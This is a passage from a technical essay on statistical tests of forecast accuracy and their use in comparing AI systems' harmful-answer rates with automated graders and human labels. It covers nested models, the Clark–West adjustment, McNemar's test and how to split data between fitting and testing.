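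Quaini (2026), in *Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts*, corrects for mismatched losses by subtracting a term built from the training loss. The term is chosen so that small errors in the fitted model no longer change the expected comparison, which in effect makes F zero. The remaining bias depends on the square of the model's error and on the product of that error with the error in the correction term. With 10,000 test observations, the uncorrected comparison generally requires model errors well below 1/100 on the relevant scale, the size of the sampling noise. The corrected comparison requires the errors in the model and the correction term to be well below 1/10.

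In Quaini's simulations with lasso models and neural networks, the correction brought false-positive rates much closer to their intended level. Bootstrapping the uncorrected comparison did not achieve this. However, the correction made the neural-network test less able to detect some large differences. The correction also requires access to the training loss and data, which evaluators rarely have for a commercial grader.

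PPI avoids this requirement. As long as the labelled answers are a random sample that nobody used to train or tune the grader, the grader's contribution cancels on average, whatever its parameters are. F is therefore zero for all of those parameters, without assumptions about smoothness, the number of parameters or how quickly the grader learned.

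## Whether the claim concerns the systems or the pipeline as fitted

West's formula describes the uncertainty in an average, but the same average can support different claims. A population-level claim says which of two models would forecast better if the forecaster knew their parameters exactly. A finite-sample claim says which forecasts better with parameters estimated from a limited amount of data. If β* stands for the true parameters, β̂ for the estimates and L for the loss, the corresponding hypotheses of equal accuracy are:

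- Population level: E[L(e₁(β*))] = E[L(e₂(β*))]
- Finite sample: E[L(e₁(β̂))] = E[L(e₂(β̂))]

West's tests and most of the early work by Todd Clark and Michael McCracken address the population-level hypothesis. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argued for testing forecasts as people make them, with estimation error included.

### When the larger model is true but forecasts worse

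Suppose an outcome equals b times a predictor plus noise, and the predictor and the noise each have a variance of 1. A small model omits the predictor, which adds b² to its expected squared error. A larger model estimates b from R observations, which adds about 1/R. With b = 0.05 and R = 100, omitting the predictor adds 0.0025 and estimating b adds about 0.01, so the small model forecasts better even though the larger one is true. The larger model forecasts better only when R exceeds 400.

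A population-level test checks only whether b is zero, so with enough data it will favour the larger model anyway. To measure how often this happens, Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, simulated data resembling US inflation and set the extra coefficients at the break-even point, where both models forecast equally well on average. Population-level tests with a nominal rejection rate of 10% favoured the larger model in 22.5% to 46.3% of samples. These tests correctly detected that the extra coefficients were not zero, but that did not make the larger model a better choice for forecasting. When a bootstrap assumed the coefficients were at the break-even point instead of zero, the rejection rate was 8.3% to 10.3% for forecasts one period ahead.

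The two kinds of test also disagreed on real data. Clark and McCracken compared 16 models of monthly US stock returns with a simple constant, using forecasts for 1970 to 2002. Only two models beat the constant. The population-level test favoured both, but the finite-sample test favoured only one. The other model's predictor, the return on long-term Treasury bonds, probably carries some information, but too little to improve forecasts with a sample of that size.

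The same conflict can arise when an evaluator decides whether to correct a grader's score. For a system with a true harmful rate of 25%, scored by the running example's grader on 1,000 test answers, the raw score's typical error is 2.9 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen correction would reduce this to 2.0 points if the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly. If the evaluator estimates them from 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers, the corrected score's typical error is 3.2 points, so the raw score is slightly more accurate.

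### Giacomini and White's fixed window

Standard large-sample theory lets R grow, so the estimates approach the true parameters and estimation error disappears. A larger model, if true, then always forecasts better eventually, which makes the theory unsuitable for testing a claim about finite samples. Giacomini and White instead keep R fixed while P, the number of test observations, grows. In the rolling version, the forecaster refits each model on the latest R observations before every forecast. Estimation error therefore remains and counts as part of the forecasting method.

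The test statistic can be the same as Diebold and Mariano's, but it now supports a claim about the method, including how the forecaster fits it. As Clark and McCracken explain in their survey, this approach allows comparisons where one model contains the other, as well as Bayesian and nonparametric methods. It also allows for some changes in the data's distribution over time.

The approach excludes forecasters who refit on all the data so far, because their estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. It also requires a window that is small relative to the test period, and Clark and McCracken note that there is little evidence on how small it must be. In their 2009 simulations, the normal approximation for one-sided tests tended to get worse as the test period grew relative to the window, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

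### A model fitted only once

Giacomini and White also allowed the forecaster to fit a model once on R observations and never refit it. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample for this case, in which the test statistic grows without limit even though the hypothesis of equal accuracy is true.

An example in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2019) shows why. The data are a constant μ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. One method always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average of the first R observations. If μ = σ/√R, predicting zero and estimating the average each add σ²/R to the expected squared error, so the two methods are equally accurate on average over many repetitions of the whole exercise.

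In any single repetition, however, the second forecaster has just one estimate. If it misses μ by z standard errors, its expected advantage in every later period is

(1 − z²)σ²/R.

The estimate therefore beats the zero forecast whenever it is within one standard error of μ, which happens 68% of the time, and loses otherwise. More test data make it clearer which of these has happened. Under a normal approximation, a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of about 11% when P equals R, 37% when P is 7 times R, and 70% when P is 40 times R. These are false positives only for the claim about the method, because the test is usually right about whether this particular fitted average is better or worse than the zero forecast.

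McCracken also uses the example to dispute Diebold's claim that the test works whenever the loss differences have a stable mean, variance and pattern of correlation. The differences in the example meet that condition, but they all share one estimation error, so even those far apart in time remain correlated.

An evaluator who trains one grader and freezes it is in the same position. Adding test answers gives a more precise estimate of how that grader scores A and B, but no information about how another grader trained the same way would score them.

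### Criticisms of the rolling version

The counterexample does not affect forecasters who keep refitting. In McCracken's 2019 simulations of one-period-ahead rolling forecasts, false-positive rates were mostly between 3% and 7%, but the test usually detected real differences less than 20% of the time unless it had 1,000 test observations. Successive fits share most of their data, so loss differences are correlated up to R − 1 periods apart, and the standard error has to account for this.

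*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020) shows that this can be difficult. In simulations with very skewed data, a window of 10 and 20,000 test observations, a nominal 5% test that ignored the correlation rejected 56% of the time, and a standard adjustment reduced this only to 22%. Splitting the test period into two blocks and running a t-test on the block averages reduced it to 6%. However, a t-test on two averages rejects only when the statistic is above 12.7, so it can detect only very large differences. With mildly skewed data, all three methods had rejection rates close to 5%.

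Zhu and Timmermann's main objection concerns a stricter hypothesis, which Giacomini and White designed for choosing a forecast under current conditions. It states that the two forecasts have equal expected losses in every period, given everything known at the time. With squared errors, the loss difference between forecasts f₁ and f₂ of an outcome y is

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂).

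When the forecasts differ, the expected value is zero only if y's expected value is exactly halfway between them. The economy is very unlikely to always follow the midpoint of two estimated forecasts.

In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, McCracken (2020) constructs cases with estimated parameters in which the hypothesis does hold, but considers them very unlikely in economic data. He gives the example of inflation forecasts from Morgan Stanley, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs. If Morgan Stanley's forecast were as accurate as each of the other two in every period, the other two would have to be identical. All three could easily be equally accurate on average, and Zhu and Timmermann's objection does not apply to that weaker hypothesis. People evaluating AI systems usually want to compare averages too, since two systems can be equally harmful overall without being equally harmful on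 every kind of request.

### Three claims about two AI systems

For AI systems A and B, an evaluator might want to claim that B scores worse under this frozen grader, that B would score worse under a grader retrained in the same way, or that B is worse by human judgement. Each claim requires different data:

| Claim | What the evaluator must treat as random | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| B scores worse under this frozen grader | The test requests and the systems' answers | Grades for both systems |
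| B would score worse under a retrained grader | The same, plus the grader's training labels and any randomness in training | Grades from several graders, each trained on fresh labels |
| B is worse by human judgement | The test requests, the systems' answers and the choice of answers for human labelling | Human labels on random samples of both systems' answers |

The claim about the frozen grader is the easiest to support. In the running example, an unpaired test on about 1,950 answers from each system would detect the raw gap of 3.5 points 80% of the time, and it would require no new human labels.

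The claim about a retrained grader is closest to Giacomini and White's. Suppose the gap between the systems varies across retrained graders with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one grader and 1,000 requests, the standard error of the average gap across such graders is about 2.6 points. Using 10,000 requests reduces it only to 2.1, because there is still only one grader. Using the original 1,000 requests with ten graders, each trained on separate labels, would reduce it to 1.9 or less.

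That calculation assumes that training rarely goes badly wrong. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, studied what a tester can learn without this assumption by running a training procedure repeatedly, without analysing how it works. They found that one fitted model is easy to judge with enough held-back data, but that judging the procedure that produced it can require many times as much data as a single training run uses.

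For example, an evaluator might want to show that a training procedure produces graders with an average error rate below 10%. Luo and Barber's bound implies that, even if the graders never made a mistake, a test at the 5% level would need about 26 times the data used to train one grader to succeed 80% of the time. If each grader needs 1,000 labels, that is 26,000 labels. The test needs this much data because a procedure might produce perfect graders in nine runs out of ten and fail completely in the other. Its average error rate would be 10%, yet 26 runs in a row would all produce perfect graders about 6% of the time.

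Luo and Barber prove similar limits on comparing two procedures. The limits don't apply if training gives nearly the same model every time, but this is hard to show for a complicated procedure.

The claim about human judgement doesn't require retraining, because PPI++ estimates the same human rate with any grader. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap between A and B, the evaluator would need human labels on both systems' answers to about 340 of 1,000 graded requests, compared with about 400 requests using human labels alone. If the claim is about people in general rather than one group of labellers, the evaluator must also treat the choice of labellers as random and use enough of them to measure how much they differ.

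None of these claims implies another. A frozen grader may penalise B's style, and retrained graders may share that bias, even if people find B's answers less harmful.

AI evaluators therefore need not adopt either side of the dispute in economics in full. A forecaster's estimation error makes the forecasts worse, so it is reasonable to count it against the method, but a grader's estimation error does not affect how harmful A or B is. An evaluator may therefore want to judge the systems exactly as trained while removing as much of the grader's error as possible.

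### A release decision and a scientific claim

A developer deciding whether to replace A with B needs the claim about human judgement, with both systems held fixed. Users will receive one particular version of B, so it doesn't matter that another training run might have produced a safer or more harmful one. Luo and Barber make the same distinction between someone deploying a fitted model and a researcher proposing a method.

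If the developer also plans to retrain its safety filter before the release, the claim about a retrained grader matters too. If the gap between A and B is normally distributed across retrained filters, with a mean of 3.5 points and a standard deviation of 2, about 4% of those filters should flag A more often than B.

A researcher who claims that B's training method produces systems that are more harmful than A's must treat the systems as random. Suppose repeated runs of either method give true rates of harmful answers with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from training alone. Even if people labelled every possible answer and found a gap of exactly 5 points, that gap would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero.

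If the evaluator could measure every run perfectly, five runs of each method would reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points, and a t-test would give an interval of roughly 2.1 to 7.9 points. In practice, the evaluator could estimate each run's harmful rate from a separate random sample of requests and human labels. The ten estimates would then vary because of both training and measurement error, so an ordinary t-test would account for both. But all ten systems would need human labels, because the grader might err differently on each.

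## Comparing systems or models when one contains the other

The Diebold–Mariano test and West's formula both require the loss difference to vary even when the two models are equally good. It doesn't vary in that case if the models are nested, meaning that the smaller model is the larger one with some parameters set to zero. Economists often compare nested models. For example, they test whether unemployment helps predict inflation by forecasting inflation with and without unemployment as a predictor.

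### Why the ordinary test fails

Suppose the larger model adds a predictor whose true coefficient is zero. If the forecaster knew every parameter, both models would make the same forecasts and the same errors, so each loss difference would be zero and so would its variance. West's theorem excludes this case. With estimated parameters, the loss differences are nonzero only because of estimation error. As the data grow, the average difference and its standard error shrink towards zero together, and their ratio approaches a non-normal distribution.

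The earlier choice between forecasting zero (the small model) and forecasting m, the average of the first R observations (the larger one), shows what that distribution looks like. Let the outcome y now be pure noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The difference between their squared errors is

y² − (y − m)² = 2ym − m².

On new data the first term averages out to zero. The second is a penalty that the larger model pays in every period because m isn't exactly zero. With P test observations, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is approximately

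DM ≈ N − ½·√(P/R)·|Z|,

where N is the noise in the test sample and Z is the number of standard errors by which m misses zero. Both are independent standard normal variables. The statistic is therefore centred below zero, and collecting more test data moves it further down.

The test is normally one-sided, because extra parameters that matter can only improve forecasts made with known parameters. A one-sided 10% test rejects when the statistic is above 1.282. In this example, it would reject only 5.3% of the time when P equals R, 4.3% when P is twice R, and 2.6% when P is seven times R.

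Clark and McCracken (1999), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, and McCracken (1999), in *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality*, derived the distributions for more general linear models. They depend on P/R, on the number of extra parameters and on how often the forecaster refits the models. These are McCracken's 10% cutoffs for the ordinary statistic when the forecaster fits the models once:

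| Extra parameters | P/R = 0.2 | P/R = 1 | P/R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 0.62 | −0.21 | −0.73 |

The cutoffs fall because each useless parameter adds about σ²/R to the expected squared error. With ten such parameters and a P/R of 2, the cutoff is negative, so a larger model that forecasts slightly worse than the small one can still be significant evidence that its extra parameters aren't zero. McCracken points out that this contradicts the familiar rule of choosing the simpler of two models that fit equally well. That rule suits the fitting data, where a tie favours the small model because the larger one always fits at least as well. On new data, estimating the extra parameters adds error to the larger model's forecasts, and if that error is big enough, a tie is evidence for the larger model.

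These cutoffs assume that the forecaster fits and judges the models by the same loss. With more than one extra parameter, they also assume that the variance of the noise doesn't change with the predictors. When the variance does change, forecasters can use a bootstrap that Clark and McCracken describe in their survey. The forecaster fits the small model to all the data, multiplies each residual from the larger model by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and adds the results to the small model's fitted values. This produces artificial outcomes for which the small model is true. Repeating the whole forecasting exercise on many such datasets shows how large the statistic becomes by chance.

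### The Clark–West adjustment

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed a simpler remedy. Let f₁ and f₂ be the forecasts from the small and the larger model, and e₁ and e₂ their errors. Since e₂ = e₁ − (f₂ − f₁), squaring and rearranging gives

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) − (f₂ − f₁)².

If the extra parameters are zero, the small model's error is pure surprise and has no relation to the gap between the forecasts, so the first term averages about zero. The second term is never positive and causes the bias. Clark and West add it back:

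adjusted difference = e₁² − [e₂² − (f₂ − f₁)²] = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁).

The forecaster calculates this for every test observation and divides the average by its usual standard error. A ratio above 1.282 is significant at the 10% level and one above 1.645 at the 5% level.

When the forecaster keeps refitting the models, these normal cutoffs are only approximate. Clark and West examined tabulated cutoffs for 400 combinations of P/R and the number of extra parameters. With a few tiny exceptions, the correct 10% cutoff was at or below 1.282 and the correct 5% cutoff was at or above that value, so a nominal 10% test should have a false-positive rate between 5% and 10%. They note that this is an observation about the tables, not a proof.

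When the forecaster fits the models only once, however, the statistic in the simple case above is approximately normal for any P/R. The adjusted difference is 2ym, which is noise with a mean of zero once m is fixed. Clark and McCracken report the same result for linear models in general. This helps AI evaluators, who usually fit only once.

Clark and West tested the adjustment in 48 simulation settings modelled on US stock returns and economic growth, with 5,000 simulated datasets in each. The extra predictors were useless, so a one-sided 10% test should have rejected 10% of the time. The median rejection rate was 8.0% for the adjusted test and 0.8% for the unadjusted one. A bootstrap of the adjusted statistic came closest, at 9.6%, but it had the advantage of using the correct form of the process that generated the data.

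The unadjusted test is so conservative, with a false-positive rate below 1%, that it misses real improvements. Clark and West simulated a case where the larger model's extra predictor reduced the expected squared error by about 5%. With 120 observations for fitting and 360 for testing, the adjusted test detected the improvement 19% of the time. The unadjusted test detected it 3.1% of the time, less often than a test that ignored the data and rejected at random 10% of the time.

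They found the same contrast in real data. One model forecast quarterly US economic growth from its own previous value, and a larger one added an index of economic activity. Over 80 forecasts from models refitted on the most recent 67 quarters, the larger model had a slightly higher mean squared error, 3.93 against 3.89. Adjusting for the average squared gap between the two forecasts, which was a little over 1, gave the larger model an advantage of about 1 and a statistic of 2.07. For monthly stock returns, adding the ratio of dividends to prices produced an adjusted statistic of only 0.04 under the same scheme.

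When the extra predictors matter, the adjusted difference overstates how much the larger model improves forecasts, because part of the gap between the forecasts is real signal and the adjustment adds that back too. With known parameters, the adjusted difference would be exactly twice the reduction in mean squared error. With known coefficients, the index of economic activity would therefore probably have reduced the error by about 0.5, not 1, and the error from estimating them on 67 quarters offset all of that gain. The test supports only a population-level claim.

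Clark and McCracken note in their survey that the Clark–West statistic is identical to a test of forecast encompassing, which tests whether the larger model's forecast contains useful information that the small model's lacks. If it does, the best weighted average of the two forecasts gives the larger model some weight, and e₁ is positively correlated with f₂ − f₁. In their 1999 paper, Clark and McCracken used such tests to study whether unemployment helps predict US inflation, with 46 quarterly forecasts from 1987 to 1998. None of the three tests of equal squared error rejected the model without unemployment, but all three encompassing tests did, though one only marginally.

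### Models that may coincide

Two models can also become identical without one containing the other. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Overlapping Models*, give the example of two models that predict stock returns, one from dividend yields and the other from the ratio of earnings to prices. The two may be equally accurate because both predictors help by the same amount, in which case the loss difference varies and the ordinary test works. But if neither predictor helps, both models reduce to the same constant. The forecaster doesn't know which case applies. Quang Vuong, who analysed this problem in 1989, called such models overlapping.

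Vuong's solution has two steps. The first tests whether the variance of the differences is zero. If the test can't reject that, the analyst stops and reports no difference. Otherwise, the analyst runs the ordinary test with normal cutoffs. The overall false-positive rate is at most the larger of the two tests' nominal rates, but it can be far lower. In Clark and McCracken's simulations of truly overlapping models, the procedure rejected about 1% of the time with a nominal rate of 10% in both steps. Clark and McCracken also propose a one-step version that uses the stricter of the normal and bootstrap cutoffs. With 100 fitting observations, its false-positive rate was 8.7% for 20 forecasts and 3.6% for 200.

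Clark and McCracken also state that the ordinary statistic is standard normal for overlapping models whenever the forecaster fits them only once. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) repeats this claim, but it conflicts with McCracken's cutoffs for nested models and holds only if P/R is close to zero. The adjusted statistic for nested models does stay normal. Suppose each model has one useless predictor and the two predictors are uncorrelated. Estimation error then worsens both models' forecasts by the same amount on average, but by different amounts in any particular case, so the ordinary statistic has a variance of 1 + P/(4R) instead of 1. A two-sided 5% test would have a false-positive rate of about 8% when P equals R, 11% when P is twice R and 24% when P is seven times R.

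Later remedies change the statistic so that its variance can't vanish. Corradi and colleagues add a small amount of random noise to the numerator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic and the matching variance to its denominator. If the models differ, the real variation outweighs the noise, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the models coincide, the noise dominates and the statistic is still normal. Because the noise is random, two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions in a borderline case. Corradi and colleagues also extend the method to comparisons of many models with one benchmark. They trace the idea of adding noise to a 2017 extension of Vuong's test by Yu-Chin Hsu and Xiaoxia Shi, which assumes independent observations. That assumption suits unrelated test questions better than economic time series.

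*A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (Pitarakis, 2020) avoids artificial noise by averaging the two models' squared errors over slightly different portions of the test data, for example all 1,000 forecasts for one model and the first 900 for the other. The averages then differ by chance even if the models are the same, but this variation can hide a small improvement. With normally distributed errors, the standard error of the difference in this example would be about 1.5% of the error variance, so an improvement of 0.5% would be hard to see. Using 980 forecasts instead of 900 would reduce the standard error to about 0.6%.

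*Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (Pitarakis, 2023) uses all the data to compare the average of e₁² with the average of e₁e₂. It calculates the first average in the usual way. For the second, it splits the observations into two unequal parts, averages each part and takes the midpoint of the two results. If the parts contain 450 and 550 observations, those in the smaller part get slightly more weight. Because of this unequal weighting, the two quantities are no longer always equal when the models are identical.

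### Nested corrections in an AI evaluation

The nested problem arises in AI evaluation when an evaluator fits two versions of a component to human labels and wants to know whether the more detailed one is better. For example, the component might be a correction that predicts the human label from the grader's score, fitted with and without a term for answer length. Or it might be a model that predicts whether a conversation will end in a harmful answer, fitted with and without the user's earlier messages as an input.

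Suppose a developer has 600 labelled answers, fits both versions of a correction by least squares on 200 of them, and tests them on the other 400. The small version uses only the grader's score, and the larger one adds ten style features, such as length and the number of lists. Their mean squared errors are 0.160 and 0.162, so the ordinary comparison suggests that the style features add no information. The average squared gap between their predictions is 0.010, which makes the adjusted difference 0.160 − (0.162 − 0.010) = 0.008. Its standard error is about 0.004, so the statistic is 2.0, which is evidence that the features carry some information about how people label answers.

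If these figures are taken at face value, a developer who refits the correction on all 600 labels should also probably include the features, although they made the predictions worse in the test. Half of the adjusted difference is 0.004, which is the gain the features would bring if the developer knew their coefficients. The larger version was instead worse by 0.002, so estimating the coefficients from 200 labels must have caused a loss of about 0.006. That loss is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the two versions should break even at about 300 labels.

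McCracken's cutoffs for ten parameters don't strictly apply here because the variance of a yes-or-no label changes with its probability. The adjusted statistic with normal cutoffs avoids this problem when the developer fits the correction once.

A developer could instead fit the larger version to all 600 labels and test directly whether its extra coefficients are zero. This uses more data and usually has more power. In one of Clark and McCracken's simulations, a full-sample test detected a real effect 31.0% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the encompassing statistic that matches Clark and West's. But the full-sample test is more prone to false positives when the same data are used to choose the model. When Clark and McCracken let the data choose which past values to include, a nominal 10% full-sample test had a false-positive rate of 20.3%, compared with 11.6% and 13.5% for two tests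 on held-back forecasts. A developer who has tried many style features before settling on ten would be wise to use held-back labels.

### Nearly identical systems

A base system and its fine-tuned version may be nested algebraically, as may a system and a compressed copy that stores the same parameters less precisely to save computing costs. But the developer didn't fit either system to the evaluation data, and the evaluator wants to judge both as they are. If fine-tuning on too little data has made a system worse, users will experience that loss, so adding it back with Clark and West's adjustment would be a mistake. The variance of the difference also doesn't vanish unless the two systems get the same grade on every item.

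Two systems are hard to compare when one contains the other, because their results rarely differ. Suppose a base system and its compressed copy answer the same 1,000 risky requests and get the same grade on 988. Of the other 12 requests, 10 get a harmful answer only from the compressed copy and 2 only from the base system, so the copy's rate of harmful answers is 0.8 percentage points higher. If the base system's rate is 10%, an unpaired test has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is too large to detect this difference.

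McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the disagreements. If the two systems are equally harmful, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability of 10 or more heads in 12 tosses is

(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.019,

and doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of 0.039. The ordinary paired test relies on a normal approximation and gives 0.021, which is too optimistic with so few disagreements.

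The evidence for a difference therefore consists of only 12 items, even though the test has 1,000. If one of the 10 was a grading mistake and both answers were harmless, the split would be 9 to 2 and the p-value 0.065. If a corrected grade moved one of the 10 to the other side, the split would be 9 to 3 and the p-value 0.15. The evaluator should read all 12 pairs of answers before reporting a result. The source of the items also matters, because eight rewordings of a single request would provide little more evidence than one.

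With five or fewer disagreements, the result can't be significant at the 5% level, even if every disagreement favors the same system, because the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. This is true however many items the test has. To detect a gap like the one in the example 80% of the time, an evaluator would need at least 1,500 requests, of which about 18 would produce a disagreement. Choosing requests on which the answers are likely to change, such as borderline ones, would be more efficient, as long as the evaluator doesn't report the resulting gap as the gap on ordinary requests.

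Developers of compressed systems usually hope to show that nothing has changed. A high p-value doesn't establish that, and a confidence interval is more informative. If the 12 disagreements had split evenly, the estimated gap would be zero, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 points either way. If there had been no disagreements in 1,000 requests, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the grades differ on less than 0.3% of requests of this kind, and the gap can't exceed that rate.

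The gap can also be zero when many answers have changed. If the compressed copy gave harmful answers to 50 requests that the base system answered safely, and safe answers to 50 that the base system answered harmfully, their rates of harmful answers would be equal, but the copy would behave differently on one request in ten. Evaluators should therefore report both counts of disagreements alongside the gap.

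### False disagreements from a grader that samples its verdicts

A language-model grader's verdict is often partly random. If it flags an answer with probability p, two independent verdicts on that answer disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 50% when p is 0.5.

Suppose the grader is consistent on 900 of the 1,000 requests but flags the answers to the other 100 only 90% of the time. Even if the base system and the compressed copy gave identical answers to those 100, the grader would give them different verdicts on about 18. These false disagreements hide real differences, although they don't increase the false-positive rate of McNemar's test because they are equally likely to favour either system. Adding 18 evenly split disagreements to the original 10 and 2 makes the split 19 to 11 and raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.20.

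The easiest remedy is to grade each distinct answer once and reuse the verdict wherever the same text appears. This removes false disagreements between identical answers, but not between answers that differ by a few words. For those, the evaluator can grade each one several times and take the majority verdict. With five verdicts per answer, the 100 doubtful requests would produce about 2 false disagreements instead of 18. Averaging the verdicts also works, but the scores are no longer yes or no, so the evaluator needs the ordinary paired test instead of McNemar's.

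An evaluator can measure how inconsistent the grading is by grading the base system's answers twice and counting how often the verdicts differ. If the systems also sample their answers randomly, the evaluator should generate a second set of answers from the base system and compare it with the first. If the verdicts differ on 25 requests between two runs of the base system, and on 27 between the base system and its compressed copy, most of the apparent change is not due to compression.

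If compression shortens the answers and the grader is stricter with short ones, McNemar's test will count the resulting false disagreements as evidence, and repeated grading won't help. Human labels can correct this. When both systems give the same text, the human labels can't differ, so people need to label only the pairs of answers that differ, or a random sample of those pairs. Labelling only the pairs that the grader scored differently could remove false disagreements but would never find the real ones that the grader missed.

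## How to divide data between fitting and testing

When an evaluator has one set of data for both fitting and testing, using more of it for one leaves less for the other. If the ratio of testing to fitting data, P/R, is small, the test has little power. If it is large, errors in the fit can dominate the result.

### The best ratio for a single fit

Clark and McCracken derived the split that gives West's test the most power. If the forecaster fits the parameters once, the variance of the average result is about S_ff/P + FBS_hhB′F′/R, where the first term is noise in the test and the second is error from the fit. Let T = P + R be the total number of observations and π the ratio P/R. Multiplying the variance by T gives

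(1 + 1/π)·S_ff + (1 + π)·FBS_hhB′F′.

A larger π reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −S_ff/π² + FBS_hhB′F′, is zero, so the best ratio is

π* = √( S_ff / FBS_hhB′F′ ).

In West and McCracken's simulated test of whether a forecasting model's average error is zero, the sizes of the fitting and testing sets affect the standard error in the same way, so the best split is half and half. With 200 observations, using 175 for one and 25 for the other would make the standard error about 1.5 times as large as an even split would, whichever set is larger.

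If F is zero, as when a forecaster both fits and compares two non-nested models by squared error, the formula gives an infinite π*. West's theory requires a finite ratio when the models are fitted only once, so the practical advice is to make the test set large. For nested models, which West's theory doesn't cover, power also tends to rise with the share of data used for testing.

Clark and McCracken suggest a rule of thumb that P/R should be at least 1 and perhaps much higher. They say that they have not proved this and that they considered only power. A high ratio makes false positives more likely in small samples, especially when the forecaster fits only once.

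They also warn against estimating π* from the data under test. Doing so requires a preliminary run of the test, after which the final statistic may not follow the normal distribution the theory assumes. An evaluator can avoid the problem by taking the ratio from an earlier study or a separate pilot. The estimate can be rough, because a ratio twice or half the best one raises the standard error by at most 6%.

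### When a human label costs more than a grade

In an AI evaluation, the test set and the calibration set share a budget rather than a pool of observations, and a human label may cost far more than an automated grade. The following calculation adapts the split to that case, using figures that do not come from a published study.

Let n be the number of graded test answers, m the number of calibration labels, and c_n and c_m their unit costs. The variance of a corrected score has the form a/n + b/m. For a fixed budget, it is smallest when the last dollar spent on grading reduces the variance as much as the last dollar spent on labels. This means a/(n²c_n) = b/(m²c_m), or

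n/m = √( a·c_m / (b·c_n) ).

The values of a and b come from Lee and colleagues' variance formula. For system A, a is p(1 − p)/J², or 0.288. If half the calibration answers are harmful and half harmless, b is 0.304. The best ratio of grades to labels is therefore about 1 when a label costs the same as a grade, and about 10 when a label costs 100 times as much. In that second case, labels still take up about 91% of the budget.

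Lee and colleagues' own allocation rule only divides the calibration labels between harmful and harmless answers, so an evaluator can use both rules. Dividing A's calibration labels this way lowers b, which raises the best ratio from about 10 to about 12.

The best ratio also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If ten systems like A share one calibration set, each label helps to correct ten scores, so the best ratio falls to about three graded answers per system for every label. If the evaluator instead wants to estimate the gap between A and B with shared calibration, and the grader errs equally on both systems, most of the calibration error cancels. The best ratio then rises to about 110 graded answers per system for every label.

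For methods that supplement human labels with grades, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived a similar square-root rule. They point out that earlier methods took the ratio of labels to grades as given. If H is the human label and G the grade, the best share of graded answers to send to people is

√( (c_n/c_m) · E[(H − G)²] / (Var(H) − E[(H − G)²]) ).

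If the grader's mean squared error is above the variance of the human labels, or too close to it, people should label everything. This is true for A, where the grader is wrong about 11% of answers, a mean squared error of 0.11, and the human labels have a variance of 0.09. But the evaluator can replace each grade with the chance that an answer with that grade is harmful, which is 47% for a flagged answer and 2% for an unflagged one. This lowers the mean squared error to 0.062. If a human label costs 100 times as much as a grade, people should then label about 15% of the answers.

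Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived a rule for labelling some answers more often than others. In most cases, the chance of labelling an answer should be proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on it. For A, this means labelling about 30% of flagged answers and 9% of unflagged ones. The estimate then weights each labelled answer by the inverse of its chance of selection to remain unbiased.

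The table applies these rules to A with a budget of $410, assuming that a label costs $1 and a grade 1 cent.

| Method | Human labels | Graded answers | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, sizes from the running example | 400 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen, best ratio | 374 | 3,600 | 3.0 |
| Human labels alone | 410 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Labels plus grades, same chance of labelling for every answer | 384 | 2,600 | 1.3 |
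| Labels plus grades, more labels on flagged answers | 380 | 3,000 | 1.1 |

The method matters much more here than the ratio. The best ratio improves the Rogan–Gladen estimate only slightly, and an estimate from human labels alone is still twice as precise.

These figures are for an evaluator who already knows the grader's error rates. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them from a pilot. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) counts every pilot label toward the total budget and notes that a pilot requires another round of annotation. When the possible gain is a reduction from 1.5 points to 1.3, a separate pilot may not be worth the trouble.

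### Choosing the split after seeing the results

A researcher can also try several splits and report the one that favours a preferred model. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how much this raises the false-positive rate. They compared nested linear models whose extra predictors were useless, refitting both models as new data arrived. The simulated researcher tried every split that used between 10% and 90% of the data for the first fit, and reported a difference if any split gave a significant result. The false-positive rates in 10,000 simulations were:

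| Intended rate | One extra predictor | Five extra predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | Nearly 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

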